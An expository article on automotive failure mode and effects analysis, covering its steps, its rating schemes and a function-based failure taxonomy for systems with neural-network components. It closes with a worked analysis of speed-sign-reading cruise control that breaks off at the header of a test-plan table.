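# Failure mode and effects analysis for systems with machine-learning components, and what it adds to trust in robustness tests

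## FMEA, robustness testing and machine-learning components

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each function of a product could fail, along with the effects and possible causes of each failure. They rank the entries by risk and decide which call for a design change or a test. Carmakers require the analysis from their suppliers, and the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2019), a US trade association, describes it as the car industry's most common method of risk analysis.

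The US armed forces set out FMEA in 1949 in procedure MIL-P-1629, which sorted failures by their consequences for safety and for the success of the system, and NASA later built its quality assurance around the method (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*). Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022).

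FMEA developed around parts such as motors, brackets and switches. Cars now also contain machine-learning components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing as rules. A common example is the software that reads speed limits from camera images. The details of how FMEA works determine whether it can handle such components and how useful the resulting tests are.

### One row of an FMEA

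AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook in 2019. One of its examples is the electric motor that raises a car window. Inside the motor, a commutation system passes current through carbon brushes to one pair of coils after another, and a small part called the brush card holds the brushes in position. Younus and colleagues reproduce the example's table row, which covers three levels of the product.

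| Level | Element | Function | Failure | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next higher | Window lifter motor | Converts electrical into mechanical energy | Torque and speed too low | Effect (severity 6) |
| In focus | Commutation system | Carries current between coil pairs | Intermittently connects the wrong coils | Failure mode |
| Next lower | Brush card body | Holds brush and spring in position | Bends where the carbon brush touches it | Cause |

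In this scheme, a function is what an element has to do, and the team must be able to measure it. The handbook recommends describing a function with an action verb followed by a noun. The Japanese Standards Association's bilingual list of corrections to the handbook, *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), confirms this wording. A failure mode is a way the element does not deliver its function as specified. Its effect appears one level up, and its cause lies one level down.

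Barsalou points out that the labels depend on which level of the system the analyst is responsible for. An engineer responsible for the brush card alone would enter the bending as the failure mode and look for its cause in a wrong dimension or a soft material. For an engineer responsible for the complete window lifter, the slow motor is a cause and the slow window is the failure mode. The suppliers' and carmaker's analyses, linked in this way, form a failure chain from a feature of a single part up to the vehicle.

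The team lists the controls for each cause. Prevention controls make the cause less likely, and detection controls reveal the cause or the failure mode before the product ships. For the brush card, a stiffness calculation would be a prevention control, and running loaded motors on a hot test bench would be a detection control.

The scheme has known gaps. Barsalou notes that FMEA deals poorly with failures that occur only when several events coincide. Rowzee (2020), in *Understanding AIAG-VDA’s FMEA Process and Approach*, objects that most design-related causes arise at the interfaces between elements, whereas the handbook directs analysts to search for causes down in the components. Her article is sponsored and promotes a consultancy's own FMEA software, but Younus and colleagues report much the same complaint from academic studies. The complaint is particularly relevant to learned components,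 because a model that reads images depends entirely on the camera's output.

### The seven steps, and three kinds of FMEA

Before 2019, North American carmakers wanted analyses that followed AIAG's manual and German carmakers wanted ones that followed the VDA's, so a supplier to both often did the work twice. The joint handbook replaced both manuals with one seven-step procedure. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a short guide from the VDA's quality management centre (VDA QMC), sets out the steps.

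The team begins with planning and preparation, deciding what to analyse, where the boundary lies and which earlier FMEA it can use as a baseline. In the structure analysis, it breaks the product down into levels, using a block diagram or a tree. In the function analysis, it assigns functions and requirements to every element. VDA QMC groups these steps as system analysis, which does not yet consider failure. If the team leaves out a function at this stage, that function will have no failure modes in the later analysis and no test.

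In the fourth step, failure analysis, the team builds the chain of effect, mode and cause. The handbook lists seven types of function failure for this step, from "no function" to "delayed function". *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) proposes an addition to the list. In the next step, risk analysis, the team records its controls and rates each chain. In the optimization step, it assigns further actions to named people with deadlines, carries them out and checks that they worked. In the last step, results documentation, which is new in the 2019 handbook, the team reports what it did about the risks and how well it worked.

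Engineers use these steps for different objects. A design FMEA concerns the product as specified, so its typical question is whether a motor built exactly to its drawings could still fail. A process FMEA concerns manufacture: here the drawing is taken as right, and the causes lie with the worker, the machine, the material or the surroundings. (Some researchers now apply it to the training of a model, as if that were a production line.)

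The third kind, the supplement for monitoring and system response, or FMEA-MSR, deals with faults that arise while the customer is driving. Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, explains that it extends the design FMEA to mechatronic systems, which combine mechanics with electronics, and links it to functional safety. The severity scale stays the same, but the team now rates how frequently the fault occurs in use and how well the vehicle monitors itself. The fault tolerant time interval is the shortest time a malfunction can last before a hazardous event occurs. If the vehicle does not detect the fault and respond within that interval, the team must give its monitoring a 10, the worst rating.

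### Severity, occurrence and detection

In a design or process FMEA, the team uses tables to rate each failure chain from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Severity ranges from 1 for an effect the customer would hardly notice to 10 for one that could harm someone. Occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise, given the prevention controls. A higher detection rating means a lower chance of finding the problem. A new and unproven test method gets a detection rating of 7 in the corrected design table, even if the team plans the test early enough to change the production tools.

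For decades, teams multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000, and worked on the failures with the highest numbers first. But very different failures can have the same RPN. A failure that could kill, but has a rare cause that the planned tests would probably catch, might be rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection. A minor nuisance with a more frequent cause and slightly weaker tests might be rated 3, 5 and 4, which gives the same RPN of 60.

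10 × 2 × 3 = 60

3 × 5 × 4 = 60

Both failure modes get the same priority, though no engineer would consider them equally risky. The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 5, and multiplying the ratings therefore has no firm meaning.

The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with an action priority of high, medium or low, which sets the order of work and does not measure the risk itself. The team reads the priority from a table that covers all 1,000 combinations of ratings and gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou compares two failures that both have an RPN of 120. The one rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection gets a high priority, while the one rated 2, 6 and 10 gets a low one. With only three grades, some failures with equal RPNs still get the same priority. For a high priority, the team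 must improve its controls or justify in writing why the present ones suffice. For a medium priority it should do one or the other, and for a low one it may leave the controls as they are.

Whether the change saves effort depends on which priorities a firm acts on. Barsalou used software to generate 10,000 combinations of ratings and compared the new grades with the common practice of acting on every RPN of 100 or more. Teams would take fewer actions than before only if they acted on high priorities alone. If they also acted on medium priorities, they would take about as many. Because the ratings were simulated, the comparison shows how the table grades them but doesn't measure the workload on any actual product.

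The handbook met resistance at first. Richard Harpster, an American FMEA specialist, replied to Rowzee in 2020 that the method was fundamentally flawed. He added that Fiat Chrysler was the only one of Detroit's big three to have issued a requirement that mentioned it, and that the company had stated a preference for the older manual. The handbook's product page, AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, now lists GM, Ford, Stellantis, BMW and Volkswagen among the firms that accept it. The American engineering society SAE has its own standard, currently SAE International's *J1739_202606 Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026). The earlier revision, from January 2021, lets teams use either the RPN or the action priority, according to Barsalou.

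### Noise factors and two meanings of robustness

A brush card that is stiff enough at room temperature may bend in a hot door. Engineers draw a parameter diagram, or P-diagram, for the function to find such dependencies before they turn up in the field. Campean and colleagues trace the handbook's version to the Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi. A box at the centre represents the system. Energy, material and information flow in on one side, and the intended output leaves on the other, along with unwanted outputs such as heat or sound. The diagram also shows the controls, which the designer can set, and the noise factors, which the designer cannot.

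Barsalou lists five sources of noise, and the window motor can illustrate all five. Parts vary, so some springs press harder than others. Parts also change over time; for example, brushes wear. The environment contributes frost and heat. Other systems interfere, for instance by lowering the battery voltage. Customers also use the product differently, and some may hold the switch after the window has closed.

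A robustness test puts the function through such variation and checks whether it still meets its specification. For example, a motor with worn brushes must still deliver its torque at minus twenty degrees on a weak battery. Taguchi wanted to make systems less sensitive to this variation, beyond what was needed to pass the test. *Robust design as a team sport* (Goetz, Campean and colleagues, 2025) describes how he measured by experiment how strongly each source of noise affected performance, then chose nominal values at which the system was least sensitive and set the tolerances around them.

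In FMEA, the failure chain gives the team a reason to test, and the P-diagram supplies the test conditions. Goetz and colleagues report that carmakers have built verification plans this way, and the revision notes to SAE International's *J1739_202101* (2021) mention a fuller account of how information passes from a design FMEA to validation test planning. The link is weaker for large systems. Campean and colleagues find that the handbook explains the P-diagram well for single components but think its guidance for whole systems is insufficient, and Younus and colleagues also find little consistent guidance on using the P-diagram in FMEA.

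Researchers in machine learning use the word robustness for something narrower. Suppose that a classifier f assigns an image x to a class. The classifier is robust at x, in one common definition, if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

that is, if no alteration of the image smaller than a chosen size ε can change the answer. The alteration may be the work of an attacker who looks for the worst possible δ. Mathematical methods exist to certify this property, but they cover only restricted classes of attack and do not scale to large networks, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). On RobustBench, a public benchmark for such attacks, accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70 percent when the National Academies reported.

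An AI module can be robust without the whole system being robust, and vice versa. A sign classifier that withstands every small change to its pixels does not help when mud covers the lens. A vehicle with a rather fragile classifier could still keep to the speed limit if a digital map corrected the classifier's errors. Goetz and colleagues observe that research has concentrated on making the AI module insensitive to unforeseen or malicious input, while internal and external noise across the whole system has not been treated systematically. They add that this is hard because physical modules mostly work with continuous quantities and the AI module with discrete ones. Fading paint on a sign may therefore leave the classifier's output unchanged for years and then flip it from 30 to 80.

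### What is different about a fitted component

An engineer can check a brush card against its drawing and review the code of conventional software against written requirements. A machine-learning component also has code, but the rule it uses to tell one traffic sign from another is in numerical parameters set by training. The National Academies argue that the data specify the component's correct behaviour, and that this specification always has gaps because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that the model behaves sensibly between the examples. Engineers cannot easily write a specification to use instead of the data. For example, it is not clear how to define formally when an image contains a car.

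A machine-learning component can also be wrong when its hardware and code have no faults. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background, because snow appeared with bears in the training images. Mislabelled examples cause similar errors, as does the tendency of training to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. A model may also perform worse, without itself changing, when conditions differ from those in its training data. For instance, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may be used on different kinds of patients at a rural one.

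When new kinds of vehicle or sign appear on the roads, the developers have to collect data and retrain the model, which creates a further difficulty for an FMEA. Unlike the brush card, which changes only when somebody changes the drawing, a retrained model can give different answers to old inputs as well as new ones, so a row that the team filled in for last year's version may not hold for this year's.

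Analysing an AI component and using AI to write an FMEA are different tasks, though a search for "AI" and "FMEA" finds both. When AI is used to write the analysis, the product being analysed need not contain any machine learning. Much of the review by Younus and colleagues concerns this use of AI. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) also does, and describes language models drafting FMEA sheets from diagrams of automotive systems. Compared with expert-validated sheets, the models were 92 percent accurate in extracting signals and classifying components and 70 to 90 percent accurate in the three ratings, but they could not reliably devise new detection measures.

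*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how three international standards for road vehicles fit together. ISO 26262 (2018 edition) covers functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, from foreseeable misuse or because the intended function is inadequate for the circumstances. ISO/PAS 8800 complements both with guidance on AI models in safety-related components.

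An example that Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analyse on paper shows the gap between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A driver-assistance feature lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Under ISO 26262, the feature falls into the lowest class, outside the safety integrity levels, because the driver remains responsible. Yet its perception software may mistake an unsuitable road for a suitable one even when no hardware or code is faulty, and the analysis under ISO 21448 rates the possible injuries as severe. A circumstance that exposes such a latent weakness is called a triggering condition.

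An engineer doing an FMEA of such a vehicle must decide what to enter for the model, and researchers disagree about where it belongs in the analysis. Campean and colleagues propose treating it as another function in the chain between the camera and the brakes. They argue that the robustness tests planned from the analysis will then cover the behaviour of every component, including the model, and so help to establish trust in the feature, meaning confidence backed by evidence. They support this with one worked case, without test results. Other researchers want lists of failures specific to machine learning, focus on how developers produce the model, or doubt that failure analysis is the right method, since problems can arise without anything failing.

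## One function-based analysis for the whole system

Engineers have many lists of failure modes, but most apply to a single technology. Mechanical engineers sort failures by what happens to the material, such as deformation or fracture. A 2020 software taxonomy by Thieme and colleagues lists 29 failure modes. Campean and colleagues reviewed this literature and found that nobody had tried any of the lists on a whole system that includes AI. A team that used a different list for each part of a car would struggle to follow a failure from one part to the next, because the lists would describe a cracked bracket and a wrong number in a computer's memory in unrelated terms.

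One proposal is to describe every part by its function, leaving materials and code aside at first. A camera, a neural network and a brake then differ only in their inputs and required outputs, so one FMEA can cover all three. The proposal starts from the AIAG–VDA handbook's list of failure types, which concerns functions rather than parts.

### Functions as changes of state

Campean and colleagues define a function as a change from an input state to an output state. Each state consists of measurable attributes of an object, such as its temperature, position or voltage, and can include time.

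Headlamps that dip automatically for oncoming traffic are an example. The whole feature's input is the road ahead, with or without an oncoming vehicle, and its output is the beam, including its brightness, reach and timing. A team could require the lamps to dip within half a second of a vehicle coming into view, and ask what would happen if they failed to dip, before deciding whether a camera or a simple light sensor will detect the vehicle.

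The analysis can start this early because the failure modes depend only on the function and its specification. The causes depend on the design, since a lens can mist over only if the design includes one. The controls and noise factors in the P-diagram also require a design, so the team adds them later.

Starting the analysis early saves money. An older approach, from military standards, starts with component failures and traces their effects upwards. Korsunovs, Doikin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Model-Based Systems Engineering Approach for Robotic Manufacturing Process Modelling*, object that this requires a finished design, so any change the analysis calls for disrupts work engineers have already done. Campean and Henshall had argued in 2012 for identifying all functional requirements early, including those for the interfaces between parts, so that engineers could check a design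 against its critical failure modes. This also addresses part of Rowzee's complaint that the handbook steers analysts away from interfaces.

New features have no record of past failures, and the review by Younus and colleagues notes that this makes naming their failure modes speculative. The team can work through a list of failure types, asking whether the function could fail in each way.

After describing the overall function, the team splits it into lower-level functions. Suppose the team chooses a camera and a neural network for the headlamps. The camera turns light from the road into a digital image, the network classifies the image as "oncoming vehicle" or "clear road", and the lamp unit sets the beam based on that class.

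road scene → image → class → beam

Campean and colleagues liken this decomposition to first-order logic, because achieving the lower-level functions achieves the higher-level one. Let A mean that the lamps dip in time, and let C, N and L mean that the camera, the network and the lamp unit each fulfil their function. Then

(C and N and L) implies A,

and therefore

not A implies (not C or not N or not L).

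If the lamps do not dip in time, at least one of the three functions has failed. This is the handbook's failure chain in logical form, with the network treated in the same way as the camera and the lamps. The inference holds only if the specifications of the three functions together guarantee that the lamps dip in time. If the team allows each part 0.2 seconds, the chain can take 0.6 seconds, and the lamps may dip late even though every part has met its specification.

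Describing the network by its function also means the team doesn't need a formal definition of a car in an image, which it lacks. The team can require the network's output class to match what is on the road, and a person can check this in a test by looking at the road. The same requirement would apply to hand-written image software or a light sensor.

### Seven failure types and an eighth

The handbook gives each type of function failure a brief explanation. The examples below apply them to the headlamps.

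| Type | Meaning in the handbook | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No function | Does not work, or suddenly fails | Both lamps go dark |
| Partial function | Loss of performance | The beam reaches 40 metres instead of 60 |
| Degraded function | Loss of performance over time | The beam weakens over the years as the lens yellows |
| Intermittent function | Starts and stops at random | The beam flickers |
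| Unintended function | Operates without a command or at the wrong time | The high beam comes on by itself |
| Exceeding function | Operates above the acceptable threshold | The low beam is bright enough to dazzle |
| Delayed function | Operates after the intended interval | The lamps dip two seconds after the command |

Engineers have a rule of thumb that a failure mode should have the same unit as the function. If the specification gives the beam's reach in metres, the failure mode should also be in metres, rather than a description like "poor lighting", so that the team can measure it in a later test.

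The 2019 handbook added exceeding and delayed function to its list of failure types. Korsunovs and colleagues still used four types in 2022: no, partial, intermittent and unintended function. Campean and colleagues consider delayed function particularly important because it brings timing requirements into the FMEA. The handbook does not present its list as complete, but Campean and colleagues see its brevity as an advantage because practitioners can use it as a quick guide to how a function might fail.

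They add an eighth type, early function, for an output that comes too soon. For example, the headlamps might return to high beam while the oncoming car is still a few metres away. Under the original list, two teams might classify such an event differently. A continuous output that was at zero before would count as an unintended function, while one that was already running and rose for a moment would count as intermittent. Campean and colleagues argue that a separate type makes inconsistent classification less likely and also prompts engineers to consider early operation. Both claims are plausible, but their study did not compare teams working with and without the extra type.

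### How the output selects the failure types

The proposal's main theoretical claim is that the type of output variable determines which failures are possible. A continuous variable, such as brightness, can take any value within a range. A categorical variable takes one of a fixed set of values, in the simplest case yes or no. Flows of energy and material usually have continuous attributes. Information is mostly categorical early in the analysis, before the team has decided how to deliver the function.

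All eight types can apply to the brightness of a lamp, but exceeding function and degraded function do not apply to the network's output. "Oncoming vehicle" is a class, so it cannot exceed a threshold, and it cannot gradually weaken because any departure from the correct class is a wrong class. Campean and colleagues treat both types as a wrong value, which they classify as partial function. The name is awkward here, because a network that reports a clear road when a lorry is approaching has fulfilled its function only in the sense that it produced an answer on time.

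The choice depends on the variable, not on whether the component uses AI. If the network estimated the distance to the oncoming vehicle in metres, its output would be continuous, and an overestimate could count as exceeding function. A conventional switch has a categorical output, so it gets the same failure types as the classifier. If this is right, a team doesn't need a separate list of failure types for AI, and it has a way to handle the mismatch Goetz and colleagues noted between continuous physical modules and discrete AI modules.

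In features such as automatic headlamps, a sensor supplies data, software chooses a response and an actuator carries it out, and this loop repeats many times a second. Campean and colleagues therefore distinguish failures that occur in one or a few instances from failures that last through the whole sequence. If the network misclassifies one of thirty images in a second, the lamps may not react at all, but if it misclassifies every image of an approaching car, they will dazzle the other driver.

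Leaving out degraded function is questionable for a learned component because the share of wrong answers can grow, even though each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the network misses one oncoming vehicle in 10,000 when the car is new. Five years later it misses one in 500, because many new vehicles have lights with a shape that was not in its training data. Each miss counts as partial function, but the table has no row for the decline. The team could add one by stating the function as a rate, for instance that the network must detect 99.99 percent of oncoming vehicles. The taxonomy allows this because a rate is continuous and can degrade, but nothing in the rule for categorical outputs would prompt an engineer to do it.

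### Content against timing

To check their list, Campean and colleagues compared it with one from computer science, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis and colleagues, 2004). That paper treats a failure as a departure from correct service, whatever the system consists of. The service can fail in its content, by providing a wrong value, or in its timing, by coming too early or too late. Campean and colleagues arranged the failure types for a categorical output in a grid of content against timing.

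| Content | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No failure | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
| Incorrect | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| None | No function | No function | No function |

The abbreviation "EF" in the original grid is confusing because the paper first uses it for exceeding function, which it later abbreviates as "ExF". In the grid, "EF" must mean early function, because it occurs only in the column for early outputs and Campean and colleagues had already ruled out exceeding function for categorical variables.

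The grid is the best support for the claim that a neural network can be analysed in the same way as other parts. The headlamp network's output class is correct, incorrect or missing, and if it arrives, it is early, late or on time. There are no other possibilities, however the network calculates its output, so a team can be sure it has a heading for every way a single output can be wrong. The grid does not show how often each kind of error will occur or on which roads.

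A correct value that arrives late is the hardest case. Campean and colleagues would call it intermittent function if the rest of the system can make up for the delay, and no function if it can't. Avizienis and colleagues had suggested grading delays by their consequences. Campean and colleagues reject this for FMEA because engineers would have to judge the failure mode and its effect at the same time, which could bias their view of the effect. They want the timing requirement to define the grades instead. For the headlamps, the requirement might be that the class arrives within 0.2 seconds, with arrival between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds graded as a minor delay and anything later as no class at all. But the obvious reason to set the limit at 0.4 seconds is that a longer delay would dazzle drivers, so the team still judges the consequences, only earlier, when it writes the specification.

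The grid also has no entry for delayed function, although the handbook lists it and Campean and colleagues stress its importance and use it in their worked case. An engineer who followed the grid would record a late class as intermittent or no function, while one who followed the handbook's list would record it as delayed. Campean and colleagues introduced early function to prevent this kind of disagreement between teams. Adding delayed function to the "late" column would easily fix the inconsistency.

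### Wrong inputs

If mud on the windscreen blurs the camera's image, the network may report a clear road when there is a car ahead. Campean and colleagues follow the handbook's guidance and treat a wrong input as a failure of the preceding function in the chain. They therefore list the blurred image in the camera's rows, and the engineers who analyse the network assume that the images it receives meet their specification.

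This rule keeps the analysis manageable because each fault appears in one place and has one team responsible for it. Without the rule, the network's rows would have to repeat every fault of the camera, and the lamp unit's rows would have to repeat the faults of both. The failure chain connects the camera's failure to its effect on the beam.

To apply the rule, the team must specify what counts as a correct input. For a camera image, it can easily specify a resolution, a colour format and a frame rate. Suppose a motorcycle approaches with the low sun behind it. The image is sharp, complete and on time, but the network classifies the road as clear. The camera has met its specification, so the fault lies with the network, which turned a correct input into an incorrect output. In the grid, this is a partial function. If the specification also required a minimum contrast between a headlamp and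 its background, the same image might count as a camera failure. Which component is at fault therefore depends on how thoroughly the team has specified the image.

Campean and colleagues use the noise factors in the P-diagram to cover conditions such as low sun. They call this a powerful complement to the failure types because it deals with how outside variation affects the input. In the example, the engineers would list low sun as a noise factor and later test the headlamps against it, but only if they had thought of it. The eight failure types would give the same rows for a neural network as for hand-written image software, even though the two might perform poorly on quite different scenes. Campean and colleagues want the analysis to be neutral between solutions, so the team has to record what it knows about its particular network's weaknesses under noise factors and causes.

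### Generating the analysis from a system model

A function-based FMEA of a whole car would be very long, and the same group has written several papers aimed at having software write part of it. The papers build on model-based systems engineering, in which engineers describe a product in one connected computer model instead of in separate documents. Such a model can record the type of data that passes between two parts. Campean and colleagues argue that software could use this information to select the failure types for each output.

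Korsunovs and colleagues built an earlier tool of this kind with the vehicle maker Arrival. It generated a process FMEA for robots that assemble a differential, the gear that lets a car's driven wheels turn at different speeds. The process had 31 steps but only eight distinct ones, so the tool could reuse much of the analysis. The engineers named each step with a verb and a noun. When the software recognised the name, it looked up the likely failure modes and causes in a dictionary of common faults. It found the effects using a matrix that showed which part characteristics depended on which operations, and the analysts had to enter those links by hand.

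Experts in the robotic process checked the resulting FMEA and found it had a good level of integrity, but Korsunovs and colleagues do not report how many entries were right or missing. The tool did not yet suggest detection controls, such as tests. It could display the causes as a fault tree, a diagram of how lower-level failures combine into a higher-level one, but only with "or" connections, which suit a simple chain where any one failure is enough to cause the higher-level failure. A car with two cameras that loses its vision only if both fail would need an "and" connection.

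*Expert-in-the-Loop Framework for MBSE-assisted Automatic Process FMEA Generation* (Campean, Korsunovs and Doikin, 2023) gives experts a larger role. They review the system model first, then the dependencies between process steps, and finally the generated FMEA. When they find a mistake in the FMEA, they correct the model or the dictionary and run the software again, because editing the table directly would make it inconsistent with the other design documents. Campean and colleagues tried the procedure on a robotic process for making an electric drive unit and report benefits in productivity and integrity, but give no figures.

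In 2025, Younus, Campean and colleagues turned from manufacturing to product design in *An ontological framework for the integration of system design and FMEA*. They linked functions, intended behaviour, physical structure and failure modes in one searchable database, and filled it with the design documents and existing FMEA of a real headlamp. An engineer could then search for all recorded causes of failure in the lens, for example. The searches also revealed gaps, such as no failure mode recorded for the low-beam lamp as a whole. Engineers at the industrial partner tried the database and gave favourable informal feedback. Younus and colleagues add that the headlamp was a typical electromechanical system and that products with embedded software and control still need case studies. They do not cite the 2024 taxonomy.

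These three projects support the claim that functions can organise a large analysis and keep it consistent with the design. They analysed an assembly process, a production process for drive units and an electromechanical lamp, so they provide no evidence about neural networks. The case for including a learned component in the same FMEA still depends on the 2024 paper.

### From functions to trust

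Campean and colleagues put their argument about trust in a single sentence at the end of the 2024 paper. It has these steps:

1. The description of the feature's functions includes the AI component.
2. The failure modes follow from the functions.
3. The engineers plan robustness tests from the failure modes.
4. The tests of the whole system therefore also cover the behaviour of the AI component.
5. The FMEA therefore contributes to trust in the feature.

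The argument is appealing. Specialists who test a headlamp network on its own would probably feed it stored images and count the misclassifications. They would not discover that the camera delivers its images late on cold mornings, or that the lamp unit ignores a change of class that lasts less than a second. A team that has traced the failure chain from the road to the beam has a reason to test for such problems, and will do so with the network installed in the system.

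Campean and colleagues demonstrate at least part of the first two steps. Their worked case is a cruise control that adjusts to speed-limit signs. They describe the camera and the AI module by their functions and list failure modes for the sign reader as a whole, but not separately for the AI module inside it. A team would enter the module's failure modes as possible causes at a later stage. The researchers conclude that their categories worked well, and they call the case a preliminary validation. Because the people who devised the taxonomy applied it themselves, and to only one feature, the case is not evidence that other engineers would arrive at the same list.

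The paper describes the third step without carrying it out. After listing the failure modes, a team should identify the effects, mark the critical ones, enter verification methods for the causes, and then extend the verification to noise factors. This is ordinary FMEA practice, and there is no obvious reason it should stop working when a network performs one of the functions. But the paper contains no test plan, so readers cannot see which conditions a team would choose for the AI component or how many.

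The fourth step is an assertion, and its meaning depends on the word "cover". Any test of the complete headlamp feature, whether or not it comes from an FMEA, covers the network in the sense that the network has to run for the lamps to dip. To justify trust, the tests would also have to include the scenes in which the network tends to go wrong, such as the motorcycle in front of the low sun. The first three steps do not ensure this, and Campean and colleagues offer no measure of how much of the model's behaviour the tests would exercise.

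They conclude only that the FMEA contributes to trust, a more modest claim than the fourth step. A well-organised analysis can do that by showing that a team has considered the AI component together with everything around it. Confidence that the headlamps will dip also requires test results.

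## Planning robustness tests for cruise control that reads speed signs

In many cars, sign recognition only displays the speed limit, and the driver decides whether to slow down. The worked example in the 2024 paper is an adaptive cruise control that changes the car's speed by itself when the limit changes. Campean and colleagues chose this feature partly because a quick search of the web and social media found many complaints from drivers and experts, some of whom advised against using it at all. Drivers and experts reported that cars had braked dangerously hard after detecting a limit that was too low, or had missed signs and carried on above the limit. The paper gives no count of these reports. A team can use them to decide which failures to look for, but not to estimate how often those failures happen.

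### What the sign reader has to deliver

A recognition module, typically a convolutional neural network, finds the signs in the camera's images, classifies them and tracks them from one image to the next. It sends the cruise control the speed limit ahead and the distance to where it begins. The cruise control then calculates how to use the engine, gearbox and brakes to reach that limit without making the passengers uncomfortable.

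The speed limit is categorical, because each country uses a fixed set of limits. The distance is continuous and measured in metres. Campean and colleagues also require the module to finish processing each image before the next arrives, so at 30 images a second it has 33 milliseconds per image. They treat this processing time as an indicator of early or delayed function rather than a third output.

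The eight failure types from their taxonomy can be applied to both outputs. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Failure type | Speed limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No function | Misses a sign that applies | Gives a limit without a distance |
| Partial | Reads 30 as 80 | Underestimates the distance |
| Degraded | Not applicable | Drifts as the camera mounting loosens |
| Intermittent | Limit comes and goes | Distance drops out now and then |
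| Unintended | Reports a limit where none applies | Gives a distance to a sign that isn't there |
| Exceeding | Not applicable | Overestimates the distance |
| Delayed | Limit arrives too late for normal braking | Car has moved on when the value arrives |
| Early | Higher limit takes effect before its sign | Value arrives before the module has settled on a sign |

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) contains an FMEA worksheet for the same kind of system. Its failure modes include confusing one sign with another, producing no output and hardware failure. A function-based analysis would instead treat hardware failure as a cause, because a dead sensor affects the driver only by making the speed limit missing or wrong. A team that lists both "no output" and "hardware failure" as failure modes may rate the same missing limit twice.

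### From two wrong limits to their causes

Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h in a town and the module reads a 30 sign as 80. The cruise control accelerates at a gentle 1 m/s², and the car reaches 80 km/h after about eight seconds and 150 metres, well inside the 30 zone. It then has seven times the kinetic energy it would have at 30 km/h. A pedestrian could be killed, so the team would rate the severity at 10.

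There are three possible causes. The camera may have delivered an overexposed image in which the gap on the left of the 3 closed up, making it look like an 8. The network may have been trained on too few faded 30 signs. Or the network may have read the sign correctly, but the message never reached the cruise control, which kept to the 80 limit from the previous road. The car behaves the same way in all three cases, so to tell them apart, the engineers have to record the image, the network's output and the message that the cruise control received, as well as the car's speed.

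The other complaint, hard braking for a limit that doesn't exist, fits unintended function. The car is doing 100 km/h on a country road when the module reports a 30 km/h limit. The car brakes, and the driver behind, who doesn't expect this on an empty road, may run into the car.

A reflection in the windscreen could make a sign appear in the camera's image where there is none. The network could also mistake another object for a sign. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which tested sign recognition on automotive hardware, shows a large decorative blue board with text that the model classified as a direction sign with 89 percent confidence. None of the model's 41 sign classes was right for the board, and requiring high confidence would not have caught the error. A false direction sign would not slow a car down, but the model could similarly mistake a speed sticker on the back of a lorry for a speed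 limit sign. At the interface, the cruise control may not receive the information that a sign applies to the exit lane, or may act on a limit that appeared in a single image.

### How late a correct limit can arrive

The module may also read a sign correctly but too late. Whether the delay matters depends on how quickly the car has to slow down. For a car that brakes steadily from speed v₀ to speed v₁ over a distance d, the deceleration is

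a = (v₀² − v₁²) / 2d.

Take a car that must slow from 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) to 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) by the time it reaches the sign. If the designers want to brake at a comfortable 2 m/s², the car needs

d = (27.8² − 13.9²) / (2 × 2) ≈ 145 metres.

If the cruise control first receives the limit at 80 metres, the car must decelerate at about 3.6 m/s² to comply in time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets rules for intelligent speed assistance (systems that help drivers keep to the limit), allows a car's speed control function to decelerate at no more than 3.0 m/s².

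| Distance at which the limit arrives | Deceleration needed | Speed at the sign if the car brakes at only 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 145 m | 2.0 m/s² | 50 km/h |
| 96 m | 3.0 m/s² | 71 km/h |
| 80 m | 3.6 m/s² | 77 km/h |

These figures divide delays into grades. A limit that arrives 145 metres or more before the sign is on time. Between 145 and 96 metres, the car can still comply, but the passengers will notice the braking. Below 96 metres, the car will pass the sign too fast unless it exceeds the cap. The car covers the 48 metres between the two boundaries in 1.7 seconds.

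The braking calculation uses the car's speed and the permitted deceleration to produce the grades that Campean and colleagues want in a timing requirement. Somebody still has to decide that 2 m/s² is comfortable for passengers, but that decision doesn't depend on which network the car uses.

The calculation can also show that the problem lies with the camera rather than the network. If the camera cannot resolve the digits on a sign until the car is 80 metres away, even an instant answer from the network comes too late. Retraining the network on the same images would not help, so the team would need a camera with a longer range or a digital map of speed limits.

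### An illustrative test plan

The table below lists tests for some of the failures above, a step that Campean and colleagues do not take. The tests are illustrative, and no manufacturer has adopted them. Only the limits of 145 metres, 96 metres and 3.0 m/s² have the basis just given.

| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Noise factor | Test | Measured quantity | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
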